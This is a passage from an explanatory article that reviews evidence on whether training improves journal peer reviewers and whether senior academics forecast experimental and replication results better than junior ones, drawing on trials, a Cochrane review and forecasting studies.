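But all three papers in the trial were bad. A reviewer who had learned to tell sound papers from unsound ones would reject them all, and so would one who had merely become harder to please. Trained reviewers did find more of the planted errors, which is some evidence of real learning, since a reviewer can't report a specific flaw without noticing it. But a more suspicious reviewer may also look harder for faults in good papers, and we can't tell how the trained groups would have judged those. A fairer test would include a few sound manuscripts and count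 how often reviewers wrongly rejected them.

Stricter reviewers may help a selective journal that receives many weak papers, but they may not help one that struggles to recognise unusual good work. The trial can't show which journals would benefit from the course.

### Which errors did reviewers miss?

Schroter and colleagues (2008) reported that reviewers across all three groups found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the paper they read before training, 2.71 in the next and 3.0 in the last. They caught biased randomisation most often. This flaw means that something other than chance influences who gets the treatment, so the trial's groups may differ from the start and the comparison can't be trusted. Over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejecting a paper reported this error, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not recommend rejection.

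Even among reviewers who rejected the papers, up to four in ten did not report the most frequently detected error. The 2004 paper acknowledged that some of them may have seen it but stopped listing faults once they had enough to reject the paper. But this can't explain the low figure among reviewers who were willing to see the paper published, because they had good reason to mention a flaw that undermined its result.

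The 2008 paper warned editors that reviewers were especially likely to miss errors about a study's context. A course on appraising trials can teach someone to check how patients were allocated, which is the same question in every trial, but it might not help much with context, because judging that also requires knowing the subject. The papers in this trial were outside most reviewers' own fields, so the reviewers may have missed more context errors than they would in their ordinary reviewing.

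### Workshops and feedback at *Annals of Emergency Medicine*

Michael Callaham, who led the long-term study of reviewers' ratings at *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, also worked on several attempts to improve them. The journal ran a four-hour workshop for reviewers in 1995, and *Effect of attendance at a training session on peer reviewer quality* (1998) compared 39 attendees with other reviewers who had similar earlier ratings and workloads. The attendees' ratings did not change significantly after the workshop, nor did the rates at which they recommended acceptance or agreed with the editor's decision. The attendees had chosen to come, so this was not a randomised trial.

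*Effect of structured workshop training on subsequent performance of journal peer reviewers* (Callaham and Schriger, 2002) tested a more elaborate four-hour course. Participants reviewed a sample manuscript beforehand, discussed its flaws and each other's reviews, and studied real reviews of other papers. In one study, 25 volunteers who took the course improved by 0.10 points over the next two years, while 25 matched reviewers who did not attend improved by 0.11.

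To avoid relying on volunteers, researchers in another study randomly selected 75 average reviewers and pursued them by email and telephone, but only 12 attended. The paper gives the attendees' average change as 0.06, but the confidence interval, −0.34 to 0.23, is centred just below zero, so the figure was probably −0.06. The control group changed by −0.10. The 12 who attended may have differed from the 63 who didn't, so the random selection did little to protect the comparison from bias.

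In the volunteer study, 81% of those who filled in an evaluation found the workshop very helpful, and 85% expected their ratings to rise. In the other workshop study, 73% scored higher on a test at the end than at the beginning. At the *BMJ*, about four in five reviewers in each trained group expected to write better reviews. Satisfaction and end-of-course tests are thus poor guides to whether a course works, though they are the easiest things for an organiser to measure.

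The journal also tried giving reviewers feedback, but this did not improve their later reviews. In two randomised trials that Callaham and others published in 2002, some reviewers received brief written feedback from editors and the score their review had earned. One trial had 51 low-rated reviewers, 35 of whom were included in the analysis, and the other had 127 average reviewers, 95 of whom were included (Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues, 2016, *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*).

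### Mentoring new reviewers

The courses may have failed because they were brief and general, so Debra Houry and two colleagues, including Callaham, tried teaching reviewers on the job. *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?* reports their trial, which randomly assigned every new reviewer at the journal between 2006 and 2010 to a mentor or to the usual arrangements. The mentors were volunteers from the top 5% of the journal's reviewers. For each of a newcomer's first three reviews, the mentor reviewed the same manuscript, and the two were supposed to discuss it by email or telephone.

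The team analysed 24 mentored reviewers and 22 controls, who together wrote 490 reviews. The mentored group's average rating was 3.5 and the control group's 3.4, a difference of 0.1 with a confidence interval from −0.4 to 0.6. Ratings fell over time in both groups, by 0.55 for each unit of time in the mentored group and 0.23 in the control group. The paper calls these rates similar. From the published intervals, the difference between them is about 0.32 with a margin of roughly 0.5 either way, so the faster fall among mentored reviewers could easily be chance. (The control group's interval is missing a sign: it is printed as −0.644 to −0.185, but only an upper end of +0.185 fits the estimate.)

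The mentoring was light, with mentored reviewers reporting an average of 2.6 contacts over three reviews, and nobody checked what the mentors said. The team excluded four people who were assigned to mentoring but never contacted a mentor, although including them in the analysis gave essentially the same results.

The control group also received some instruction. The journal sent every new reviewer written guidance, pointed them to an online course, and showed them the other reviewers' comments and the editor's letter after each decision. The trial therefore tested whether a few conversations added anything to this, and could not show whether new reviewers learn from reading other people's reviews. One machine-learning conference got good reviews from mentored novices, but it had first selected them with a test, so the result can't be attributed to mentoring alone.

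### What small trials can rule out

The trial found no significant difference, but its data are consistent with the programme making reviews either noticeably better or noticeably worse. The confidence interval runs from −0.4 to 0.6. Houry's team argued that this was not wide, but the journal's editors regard half a point as important.

The reason is the spread of reviewers' scores. The width of the interval implies that reviewers' averages had a standard deviation of about 0.86 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ when the standard deviation is σ, a trial needs about

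n = 15.7 × (σ/Δ)²

people in each group. For a difference of half a point, that is 15.7 × (0.86/0.5)², or about 47 per group, roughly twice what the mentoring trial had. With 22 and 24 people, the trial had only about an even chance of detecting a real half-point gain.

Detecting a gain of a quarter of a point would take about 186 people in each group. *Annals* recruits 10 to 20 new reviewers a year, so enrolling enough people for both groups would take at least 19 years. A single specialty journal cannot run a trial that large, and the small trials at *Annals* are only weak evidence against a modest benefit from training.

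The volunteer workshop study has the same problem. Attendees and controls differed by only 0.01 points, but combining the two published intervals gives a margin of nearly half a point in either direction. The near-exact match was partly luck, and it is not strong evidence that the course did nothing.

The *BMJ* trial is more informative because it was much larger. At six months, no confidence interval for a difference in rated quality extended above 0.29 points. This is below the 0.4 points that the researchers thought an editor would care about, so the trial rules out a large lasting gain in ratings from a day's training of this kind.

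### The Cochrane review

Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of health care evidence, published *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* in 2023. It covers ten randomised trials, found by a search that ended in April 2022. Seven measured outcomes for individual reviewers (722 in total) and three for manuscripts (491 in total). Cochrane concluded that training may lead to little or no improvement, but had low confidence in most of the evidence.

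| Outcome | Evidence | Effect of training (95% interval) | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found, of 9 | 1 trial, 418 reviewers | 0.55 more (0.20 to 0.90) | Low |
| Rated quality of reviews | 1 trial, 418 reviewers | 0.13 standard deviations higher (−0.07 to 0.33) | Low |
| Change in rated quality | 5 trials, 258 reviewers | 0.15 standard deviations lower (−0.39 to 0.10) | Low |

Trained reviewers found an average of 3.25 out of nine errors, and untrained reviewers found 2.7. These numbers match the *BMJ* trial's last test with the workshop and package groups combined, so this appears to be the result that Schroter and colleagues had found no longer significant. In this analysis, the interval excludes zero. The two analyses are consistent on the size of the effect, but combining the trained groups gives a larger sample, and Schroter and colleagues also adjusted for reviewers'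 earlier scores and for making several comparisons. The *BMJ* reviewers probably kept some of what they had learned, perhaps enough to find half an error more, but a single trial with heavy dropout can't establish this firmly.

The five trials that measured changes in ratings give the strongest evidence against training. Each was too small to be decisive, but together they rule out an average gain of more than 0.10 standard deviations. That would be less than a tenth of a point if ratings vary about as much as they did in the workshop study. Taken literally, this excludes even the quarter-point gain that no single journal could detect.

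The average effect shouldn't be taken too literally. Its interval accounts for chance but not for people dropping out, ignoring the training or never turning up. The average also combines different kinds of training, so it can hide one that worked. The Cochrane reviewers doubted whether the studies had measured review quality validly. A course that taught people to find one more serious flaw might barely affect an editor's rating of their reviews.

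Still, the ratings were somewhat sensitive to improvement. In the *BMJ* trial, two to three months after training, the package group was ahead by about 0.5 standard deviations in errors found and about 0.4 in rated quality. If reviewers had learned that much from the *Annals* courses, the editors' ratings would probably have reflected some of it.

### Agreement on grant proposals

Two of the ten trials concerned grant proposals and measured how closely reviewers agreed. Agreement matters to a funding agency because a proposal's chances shouldn't depend on who reads it. In one trial, 75 reviewers scored proposals with or without first watching a training video. The difference in agreement was 0.14 points, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.35, and Cochrane rated the certainty as very low. According to *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding*, a synthesis of research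 on grant review, the reviewers scored summaries rather than full proposals. Using summaries makes the task easier to teach but less like actual grant review.

The other trial, with 41 reviewers, compared individual feedback on their scores to general information about scoring. The change in agreement differed by 0.18 points between the two (−0.14 to 0.50). Neither trial showed a benefit or ruled one out.

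Even if training clearly made reviewers agree more, that would not show that their judgment had improved. If a course teaches everyone to give a 3 to any proposal without pilot data, their scores will converge whether or not pilot data predict success. Better agreement removes some of the luck from a funding decision, but an agency would have to compare scores with what the projects later achieved to know whether its decisions had improved.

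### Help with the review at hand

Some journals and conferences have tried to improve each review instead of teaching the reviewer. The most common method is a checklist of things a paper should report, such as how many patients dropped out. The Cochrane review includes two trials, covering 421 manuscripts, in which journals emailed reviewers to remind them to check such items. Papers published after these reminders reported 2 percentage points more of the items than papers handled in the usual way, with a confidence interval from −2 to 6. This near-zero difference is the only result in the review with moderate certainty.

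Bruce and colleagues also found no improvement from checklists in two trials at the Spanish journal *Medicina Clínica*, but adding a statistician to the reviewers did help. It raised the quality of the final manuscripts by 0.58 standard deviations (0.19 to 0.98), based on about 100 manuscripts. This is one of the larger effects in the literature, and it came from bringing in a reviewer with years of training, which a four-hour workshop can't provide.

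Since the Cochrane search ended, artificial intelligence has made individual feedback much cheaper. Thakkar and colleagues tested an AI system that commented on reviewers' drafts at ICLR 2025, a large machine-learning conference (*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, 2025). The system checked for vague criticisms, misunderstandings of the paper and unprofessional remarks. It sent optional suggestions on more than 20,000 randomly chosen reviews, and 27% of the reviewers who received them revised their reviews. The revised reviews were on average 80 words longer, and researchers who did not know which version was which found them more informative.

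This trial is far larger than any of the training trials, and it addresses the problem Houry's team identified, that feedback usually arrives long after the reviewer has stopped thinking about the paper. But it measured the reviews that the system had helped with and the discussions that followed. It did not test whether the same people later wrote better reviews without the system, so it can't show whether they learned to be specific or accepted the suggestions and forgot them.

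The extra length alone may also have impressed the raters, as padding did at NeurIPS. The ICLR revisions responded to particular weaknesses, so some of the gain is probably real, but it is hard to say how much. To test whether feedback builds a lasting skill, a conference could give it to a random half of its reviewers one year and compare both halves' unaided reviews the next, preferably on papers with planted errors.

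### Short courses for people who are already trained

The trials all tested training that was short compared with the participants' earlier education. Workshops lasted four hours or a day, and mentoring consisted of two or three exchanges. If a doctorate takes three years at 1,600 hours a year, a four-hour workshop adds less than 0.1% to those hours. Journals also already trusted the participants to review. The mentoring trial required new reviewers to have published at least two papers as first author, and everyone who answered its survey had already had some training or mentoring in reviewing or appraisal.

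The trials show that a short course is unlikely to greatly improve a journal's reviewers, but not whether years of supervised criticism teach students to judge research. Someone who had never learned what randomisation is for would presumably gain a lot from learning it, but the trials did not include such people.

For longer training, the earlier comparisons between reviewers gave mixed results on whether those who had studied epidemiology or statistics wrote better reviews. Even if they consistently had, the training might not be the reason, since careful people may be more likely to study statistics.

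Schroter and colleagues suggested testing training that falls between a one-day workshop and a year of postgraduate study. Patel (2014), in *Why training and specialization is needed for peer review*, proposed that people who review randomised trials might be trained, appraised and periodically re-approved for that work. *Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training* recommends longer, structured programmes in which reviewers practise on test manuscripts, so that teachers can see which problems the reviewers miss.

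The most obvious weakness of the courses that journals have tried is the lack of feedback on missed errors, which practice on test manuscripts can provide. Reviewers in the *BMJ* trial assessed three papers with planted errors, but the errors were used to measure their performance rather than to teach them. In ordinary reviewing, nobody knows all of a paper's faults, so a reviewer who misses one may never find out. A programme that taught with planted errors could show reviewers what they had missed within minutes of finishing, and could do so dozens of times. None of the trials above tested this.

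## Do senior academics predict experimental results better than junior ones?

Terseness can lower an editor's rating of a professor's review, but it doesn't affect the accuracy of a forecast. The most detailed comparison of senior and junior forecasters is DellaVigna and Pope's *Predicting Experimental Results* (2016). The two economists ran a large experiment and asked academics at every career stage to predict its results.

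In May 2015, DellaVigna and Pope had 9,861 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay, press the "a" and "b" keys in turn for ten minutes. Participants earned a dollar for taking part and scored a point for each pair of presses. Each person was randomly given one of 18 versions of the instructions, called treatments, with about 550 people in each. The treatments differed in essentially one paragraph, on what the person stood to gain. One offered a cent for every 100 points, another gave the cent to the Red Cross, and another offered no bonus but mentioned that many earlier participants had scored more than 2,000.

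Forecasters first saw the average scores for three treatments, to become familiar with the task. People scored 1,521 points with no bonus, 2,029 with 1 cent per 100 points and 2,175 with 10 cents. The forecasters then predicted the average for each of the other 15 treatments on a slider from 1,000 to 2,500. To prevent leaks, the two economists did not look at those 15 results until the academics had answered.

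Some of the forecasts needed little more than common sense. People paid 4 cents per 100 points should score between those paid 1 cent and those paid 10 cents. The actual score was 2,132, so any forecast in that range was off by at most 103 points. Other forecasts drew on research. For every 100 points, one treatment offered a 1% chance of $1 and another a 50% chance of 2 cents, both worth a cent on average. Behavioural economists have long argued that people overrate small chances, and the academics' average forecast put the 1% chance slightly ahead, at 1,967 points against 1,941. The 1% chance actually produced the lower score, 1,896 against 1,977.

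To find forecasters, the economists listed over 600 researchers, mostly from conferences on behavioural economics and decision-making, and invited the 314 who had some connection to at least one of them. Of these, 208 completed every forecast: 45% were full professors, 15% associate professors and 36% assistant professors, and the rest were postdocs and research staff. The economists also gave the survey to 147 PhD students at eight American economics departments, 158 undergraduates, 160 MBA students and 762 online workers who had not taken part in the original experiment.

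### Rank, citations and topic

The academics' forecasts missed by 169 points on average, or about 9% of the typical score. Random guesses across the slider's range would have missed by 416, so the academics clearly knew something. DellaVigna and Pope then looked for what the better forecasters had in common, using an equation of this form:

accuracy = *a* + *b* × expertise + difficulty of the treatment + place in the survey + chance

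Accuracy is the negative of a forecast's absolute error, so higher is better. The difficulty term allows for some treatments being harder for everyone to predict, and the place term allows for people tiring as they go. Expertise can be any trait, such as being a full professor, and *b* is the average gain in accuracy that goes with it. One person's 15 forecasts tend to be good or bad together, so the economists widened the margins of error rather than treat the forecasts as independent.

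The table shows how each group compared with assistant professors. The intervals follow from the published standard errors.

| Group | Average error compared with assistant professors | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Postdocs and research staff | 16 points smaller | 40 smaller to 8 larger |
| PhD students | 8 points larger | 8 smaller to 25 larger |
| Full professors | 16 points larger | 1 smaller to 33 larger |
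| Associate professors | 24 points larger | 1 larger to 46 larger |

The estimate for postdocs and research staff rests on only about eight people. The result for full professors is more useful, because the interval almost rules out that they predicted better than assistant professors. The estimated gap in assistant professors' favor is modest. Academics' average errors had a standard deviation of 56 points, so if errors follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen assistant professor would predict more accurately than a randomly chosen full professor about 58% of the time.

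More-cited researchers also predicted less accurately. Each doubling of a researcher's Google Scholar citations was associated with an error about 3 points larger, a statistically significant difference. By this estimate, someone with 10,000 citations would miss by about 20 points more than someone with 100.

When the economists put rank, citations and field into the equation together, none had a statistically significant effect. The extra error for full professors fell from 16 points to 7, and the estimated effect of citations fell by almost half. This doesn't show that the gap between senior and junior academics disappeared, because full professors have had longer to collect citations, which makes the effects of rank and citations hard to separate. In the combined analysis, the error of a full professor with 10,000 citations is 14 points larger than that of an assistant professor with 500,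 with 7 points due to rank and 7 to citations. That is close to the original 16. The paper doesn't report a joint test of the two effects, so it is unclear whether the 14-point difference could be due to chance.

The safest conclusion is that seniority did not make predictions more accurate, and the evidence that it made them less accurate is weak. The abstract of the journal version of DellaVigna and Pope's *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018) is similarly cautious, reporting only that citations, rank, field and experience with the setting "do not correlate with accuracy".

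The test of topic expertise was stricter because it compared each academic's accuracy on treatments whose topics they had written about with their accuracy on the others. If topic expertise helps, the first should be higher. The economists used CVs to record whether each person had written a paper on the subject of each treatment. For instance, an academic who had published on impatience but not on generosity counted as an expert on the treatments that delayed payment but not on those that gave money to charity.

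Senior academics did not predict results better than junior ones. Forecasts by people who had written on the topic were 9 points less accurate than other forecasts. That difference could easily be chance, but the data rule out a benefit of more than 8 points. Having written a highly influential paper on the topic was associated with a 16-point gain in accuracy, but the margin of error is nearly 50 points either way, so the estimate is too imprecise to tell us much.

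Two other kinds of expertise made no clear difference. About half of the academics had used Mechanical Turk in their own research, but they predicted its workers' behaviour no better than the others did. PhD students who specialised in behavioural economics did no better than other PhD students, although most of the treatments came from that field.

### Academics compared with laypeople

If rank makes no difference among academics, academic training might still matter, and here the answer depends on how one scores the forecasts.

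| Group | Average absolute error (points) | Rank-order correlation | Error on the 4-cent treatment | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 169 | 0.42 | 88 | 21 |
| PhD students | 171 | 0.48 | 104 | 21 |
| Undergraduates | 188 | 0.45 | 163 | 16 |
| MBA students | 198 | 0.37 | 126 | 22 |
| Online workers | 272 | 0.42 | 265 | 10 |

Academics and PhD students had nearly the same absolute error, and both did better than undergraduates, MBA students and especially online workers. Academics' rank-order correlation showed no statistically significant difference from that of any lay group. The comparison with online workers is precise enough to rule out an advantage for academics of more than about 0.04 in correlation.

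Laypeople had larger absolute errors mostly because they misjudged the overall level of the scores. A quarter of the online workers predicted an average score across the 15 treatments that was at least 200 points too low, and almost no academics did. The online workers made the same kind of mistake as Ruth in the earlier example of the reminder letters, except that she guessed too high.

DellaVigna and Pope checked this explanation with an ordinary correlation, which also ignores a constant offset, and the groups again came out level. They also fitted a model in which each forecast is the true score plus three kinds of error:

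forecast = true score + error everyone makes on this treatment + error this person makes on every treatment + chance

Some people guess too high or too low on every treatment, which increases their absolute error but doesn't change how they rank the treatments. This error had a standard deviation of 77 points among academics and 167 among everyone else, including PhD students. The error that forecasters shared on a given treatment was larger among academics, at 107 points against 67, so academics tended to be wrong in the same direction as one another. The economists suggest that these shared errors may come from a common misreading of the literature. For example, one treatment paid only 1 cent per 1,000 points. Earlier research had suggested that a tiny payment can motivate people poorly, and the academics expected a score of 1,657, but the workers scored 1,883.

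The academics' advantage in predicting the overall level may also come more from care than from knowledge. Forecasters could get the level from the three scores at the top of the survey. Online workers missed the 4-cent score by 265 points on average, so many must have ignored the information they were given. They spent half as long on the survey as the academics did, and none opened the practice task, which 44% of the academics tried.

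The rank-order comparison has two weaknesses. The economists added it only after seminar audiences suggested it, although this is less of a concern for a finding of no difference than for a surprising difference. The measured order of the treatments is also partly luck. Four of them averaged between 1,883 and 1,918 points, with standard errors of 26 to 29, so repeating the experiment might well reorder them. This lowers everyone's correlation slightly and could hide a small advantage for one group.

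### What the academics expected

After making their forecasts, the academics estimated how many of their 15 would fall within 100 points of the truth, and made the same estimate for other groups of forecasters. They expected about six of their own forecasts to be this accurate, and about six were. They expected other academics to do slightly better.

Their views about who would do best were mostly wrong. They expected the 15 most-cited participants to beat the average, but those 15 did somewhat worse. They expected people with psychology doctorates to do better than average, but this group, if anything, did worse. They expected PhD students to do clearly worse than academics, but the students did just as well. Among the students, they expected specialists in behavioural economics to do best, but the specialists did no better than the others.

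The academics correctly predicted that MBA students and online workers would be less accurate. They also expected online workers who had tried the button-pressing task to forecast noticeably better than those who hadn't, but trying it made no real difference.

The shortfall among the most-cited academics could be chance, because there were only 15 of them. The evidence that academics' beliefs were wrong is stronger, because the results for citations and for PhD students both support it. In this study, an academic would have gained nothing by giving extra weight to a famous colleague's advice on which treatment would work.

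### Were the prominent academics in a hurry?

Busy professors might have skimmed the survey, in which case the results would reflect effort rather than judgment. The rewards were unlikely to prevent this. The economists drew five forecasters at random and paid each $1,000 minus 1/200 of their average squared error, which comes to about $750 for a typical academic. Because 673 academics and students were in the draw, perfect forecasts would have raised a typical academic's expected winnings by less than $2.

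DellaVigna and Pope found little sign that academics with higher rank or more citations finished faster or took less care. Academics who put in more effort did not forecast better either. Those who spent more than 25 minutes had errors 24 points larger than those who spent five to ten minutes, and opening the practice task or the full instructions made no measurable difference.

Time spent on the survey is a crude measure of effort, because the clock kept running if someone left the page open and stepped away. A distracted professor may also spend as many minutes as an attentive one. To test effort more directly, the economists offered about 250 online workers up to $5 each for accuracy, instead of a small chance of a larger prize, and stressed that careful answers would pay. The workers' forecasts did not improve. But online workers had already done worst, and their results can't show how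 professors would respond to higher stakes. The study did not randomly offer some professors a substantial reward for accuracy, which would answer that question.

Haste could explain the results only if it also affected senior academics more than junior ones, but assistant professors seeking tenure are busy too.

### Forecasters who were already successful

The academics in the study were a select group from the circles of two well-known economists, and most had taken part in leading conferences. Such selection usually weakens any link between a trait and performance. Among professional basketball players, for example, height predicts little about who scores most. In a wider sample of academics, the more accomplished ones might forecast better.

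This objection is stronger for citations than for years of experience. The study covered nearly every stage of a research career, from PhD students to full professors, a wide enough range to show a benefit of experience. Selection can shrink a true advantage but would not by itself turn it into a disadvantage.

Differences in who took part could still bias the comparison. Based on the published percentages, about nine in ten of the invited assistant professors completed the survey, but only a little over half of the full professors did. The invited academics averaged 7,714 citations and those who took part averaged 6,326, so more prominent academics were more likely to decline. The study would overstate full professors' accuracy if those who agreed were more motivated than those who declined, and understate it if the best-informed professors were too busy to answer, which the data can't rule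 out.

Like the surveys of reviewers, the study compares people at a single point in time, so differences between generations could hide a benefit of experience. Assistant professors in 2015 had trained after behavioural economics became an established subject, while many full professors had trained before. Tenure could bias the comparison in the opposite direction. If the assistant professors who never get it are weaker judges, their departure would make full professors look better.

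The most serious limitation is that all 15 forecasts were about one simple task done by one kind of participant. The survey also gave everyone three results from the same task, which removed one advantage that experience might have brought. A professor who has watched dozens of field trials fail may know better than a PhD student that a programme for schools in rural India will have a tenth of the effect its designers expect, but that knowledge doesn't help in forecasting the results of a ten-minute button-pressing task.

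### Forecasts of other experiments

Later studies cover a wider range of experiments but offer little new evidence on academic rank. In *Stability of Experimental Results* (2022), DellaVigna and Pope changed several features of the original experiment, including the participants and the task, and asked how well people could predict whether the results would change. According to the business school magazine Chicago Booth Review, the forecasters were 70 behavioural experts, economics PhD students and people who had done the tasks, and one of the new tasks was a coding exercise.

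The results were the same across demographic groups, and more stable than the experts had expected. Changing the task made a larger difference, mostly because the new task added noise. Someone who assumed that nothing would change would have predicted the results very well, whereas the experts' forecasts were "not that informative". The economists' summary and the magazine's account both treat the experts as a single group, so neither shows whether senior experts did better than junior ones. One reason to trust experienced researchers is that they are supposed to know when a result will carry over to a new setting, but these experts overestimated how much the participants' backgrounds would matter.

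Comparing forecasters with a simple rule, and not only with one another, is useful because they may agree and still predict no better than the rule. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) applied this check more generally. It found that behavioural scientists' predictions were consistently no better than those of simple models, and often worse. The scientists overestimated how well interventions work and how strongly certain psychological effects, such as impatience, influence people. This shared bias may explain why publishing on a topic didn't help in the button-pressing study, since researchers who study an effect may come to expect too much of it. But this is a conjecture, because that study found no significant difference between academics' forecasts on their own topics and on others.

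The largest collection of forecasts covers many projects, so its findings don't depend on a single task. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) studied all 100 projects posted between 2020 and 2024 on the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers collect predictions before results are known. The projects attracted 53,298 forecasts, and results were available for 66 of the projects. On average, forecasters overestimated the effects of treatments, but their average forecast was still a good guide to the actual effect.

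Academics were only slightly more accurate than non-academics, and expertise in a field did not help. The button-pressing study's result on topic expertise therefore holds across dozens of different projects. The small gap between academics and non-academics is also consistent with that study, although laypeople who choose to visit the website are probably unusually interested in research, which would narrow the gap. The summary of the findings does not compare professors with junior academics, so the 208 forecasters in the button-pressing study remain the best direct evidence on rank.

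DellaVigna and Vivalt did find one group of experienced forecasters who were more accurate, a panel of motivated people who made forecasts repeatedly. Repeat forecasters in general were not more accurate, so practice alone doesn't seem to explain the panel's accuracy. Its members may have been better from the start, or they may have cared enough to study their mistakes and learn from them.

Confidence didn't reliably predict accuracy either. On the platform, people who were more confident in a forecast tended to be less accurate. In the button-pressing study, confident students and online workers made smaller errors, but among academics the link was weak and not statistically significant. For academics, expecting to get five more of the 15 forecasts right was associated with an average error only about 8 points smaller.

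## Can experienced scientists tell which published findings will hold up?

Scientists usually judge work quite different from a ten-minute button-pressing task. Reviewers, and researchers choosing which results to build on, have to decide whether a published finding is sound. Other researchers can check that decision by repeating the study with new data. In one early project, psychologists repeated 100 published studies and matched the original results only 39% of the time, according to The New York Times (2026), so scientists have many failures to try to predict.

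Predicting whether a finding will replicate is a harder test of scientists' judgment than matching an editor's opinion. The same fluke may fool both the editor and the reviewer, but it will probably not recur when another team collects new data. Predicting replication is also harder than spotting planted errors, which are all on the page, because a finding can fail to replicate even when nothing in the paper looks wrong.

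The success rate of replications depends on how researchers define success. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner and colleagues (2026) evaluated replications with thirteen methods, which gave success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The most common method counts a replication as successful if it finds a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original.

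### Cancer researchers and trainees

Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman (2017), in *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce*, asked 138 experts and a comparison group of 58 trainees for forecasts about six mouse experiments that the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology was about to repeat. The experts had written papers that cited one of the original studies or covered similar topics. On average they were 47 years old and had published about 90 papers. The trainees were graduate students and postdocs in cancer-related programmes at two universities.

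For each experiment, forecasters estimated the probability that the replication would find a significant effect in the same direction as the original, and the probability that the effect would be at least as large. The experts' forecasts averaged 75% for the first and 50% for the second. Five of the six replications were finished when the paper came out, and none had produced either result.

The experts' mean Brier score was 0.40, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%. Only about one in five experts did better than 0.25. For forecasts of statistical significance alone, the mean score was 0.55. Excluding forecasts of exactly 50%, only 20% of these were on the correct side of 50%.

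The trainees forecast only three of the studies, so a fair comparison uses the experts who forecast the same three.

| | Experts | Trainees |
|---|---|---|
| Significance: mean Brier score | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Significance: forecasts leaning the right way | 30% | 24% |
| Effect size: mean Brier score | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Effect size: forecasts leaning the right way | 59% | 68% |

The experts were somewhat better at forecasting significance, by 0.08 (95% interval 0.02 to 0.18). On effect size, the two groups had the same mean score, but the trainees' forecasts leaned toward the correct outcome more often. The groups were about equally confident, at 77% and 76%.

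### When every replication fails

When every replication fails, the Brier score for a stated probability *p* is *p*², so anyone who gave lower probabilities scored better, whatever their reason. Always saying 66% would earn the experts' score of 0.43 on significance, and always saying 71% would earn the trainees' 0.51. The experts' whole advantage therefore amounts to giving probabilities about five percentage points lower.

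Suppose a cynic gives every study a 20% chance of replicating, while a discerning colleague gives 90% to studies that will replicate and 60% to studies that won't. If all the studies fail, the cynic scores 0.04 and the colleague 0.36, where lower is better. If half of them succeed, the cynic scores 0.34 and the colleague 0.19. Every replication in the cancer study failed, so the cynic would have scored better there despite being unable to tell the studies apart. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that this lack of variation limited their ability to test whether researchers could tell the studies that reproduce from those that don't.

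The same problem affects the study's best evidence that experience helps. Experts with a higher h-index gave lower forecasts and so scored better. The correlation between h-index and forecast was −0.18 for significance and −0.15 for effect size, so h-index accounted for about 3% and 2% of the variation in forecasts. On effect size, experts with high h-indices averaged a Brier score of 0.17, and their forecasts favored the correct outcome 81% of the time.

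Knowing how often findings fail is part of good judgment, so this result reflects more than pessimism. A laboratory head needs that knowledge before spending two years building on a paper. The pessimists were also closer to the truth about their field. The cancer project eventually repeated 50 experiments, and fewer than half of the results held up, according to The New York Times. If 45% of findings replicate, someone who always gives a finding a 75% chance of replicating will score 0.34 on average, and someone who always gives it 60% will score 0.27 (lower is better). The more sceptical researchers would probably have stayed ahead in a larger sample, though by less.

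But a high h-index is a sign of accomplishment as well as long service. Benjamin and colleagues also examined age, which wasn't among the characteristics most strongly related to the forecasts, as it should have been if years in the laboratory taught people to be sceptical. Sceptical people may instead be more likely to become successful scientists, perhaps because they waste less time on false leads. The h-index result also conflicts with the button-pressing study, in which more-cited academics forecast slightly worse. Both effects are small, and only about 6% of the invited experts took part in the cancer study. Their average h-index was 25.6, compared with 32.4 in a random sample of those who didn't take part.

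### Specialists trusted their own field's findings more

Experts' forecasts were worse on their own topic. Benjamin and colleagues compared experts' forecasts about the study through which the team had found them with their forecasts about the other studies. For statistical significance, the mean Brier score (lower is better) was 0.61 on their own topic and 0.52 on the others, though the interval for the difference, −0.01 to 0.15, just includes zero. Experts were more clearly optimistic about their own topic, giving a probability of at least 75% in 63% of those forecasts and 51% of the others.

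Many of these specialists were in the sample because they had cited the original paper. Researchers who cite a finding have often built their own work on it, and those who doubted it may never have cited it. The study therefore can't separate the effect of knowing a subject from the effect of being committed to its results. This may hardly matter to a journal editor, since the specialists available to review a paper usually cite similar work.

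The experts may also have judged the biology correctly but failed to predict the replication results because the replications were flawed. Critics argued that the project's fixed protocols kept the replicating laboratories from adjusting when problems arose, and two of the five replications were widely considered uninterpretable. The two replications that drew the most criticism had the second- and third-highest average forecasts for significance, so even if the flaws were foreseeable, the experts did not foresee them.

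### Beginners and experienced judges

In a later study, *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, Marcoci and colleagues (2025) took 100 claims from papers posted online in early 2020, before peer review. Other teams repeated 35 of the studies. Of the 29 repeated with enough data for a reliable test, 19 replicated, so there were both successes and failures to predict.

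The forecasters, 88 beginners and 98 "experienced" participants, worked in groups of four to six. The beginners were undergraduates at one American university who received course credit. Each person read a claim and privately estimated how likely it was to replicate. They then saw the others' estimates and reasons, discussed them, and gave a final estimate.

"Experienced" participants were those who had taken part in at least one earlier exercise run by repliCATS, an Australian-led project in which groups assess research claims. Of the 98, 57 were graduate students, 16 were early-career researchers, 16 were mid-career and 5 were senior. A quarter had doctorates. They had taken more statistics courses than the beginners and did much better on a quiz about statistics and research practices, scoring 11.9 out of 22 against 6.6. But they had no special knowledge of the subjects, which ranged from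 humour in locked-down Italy to the severity of COVID-19 in older Mexicans. The study therefore compares mostly graduate students with undergraduates and can't show how professors would have done.

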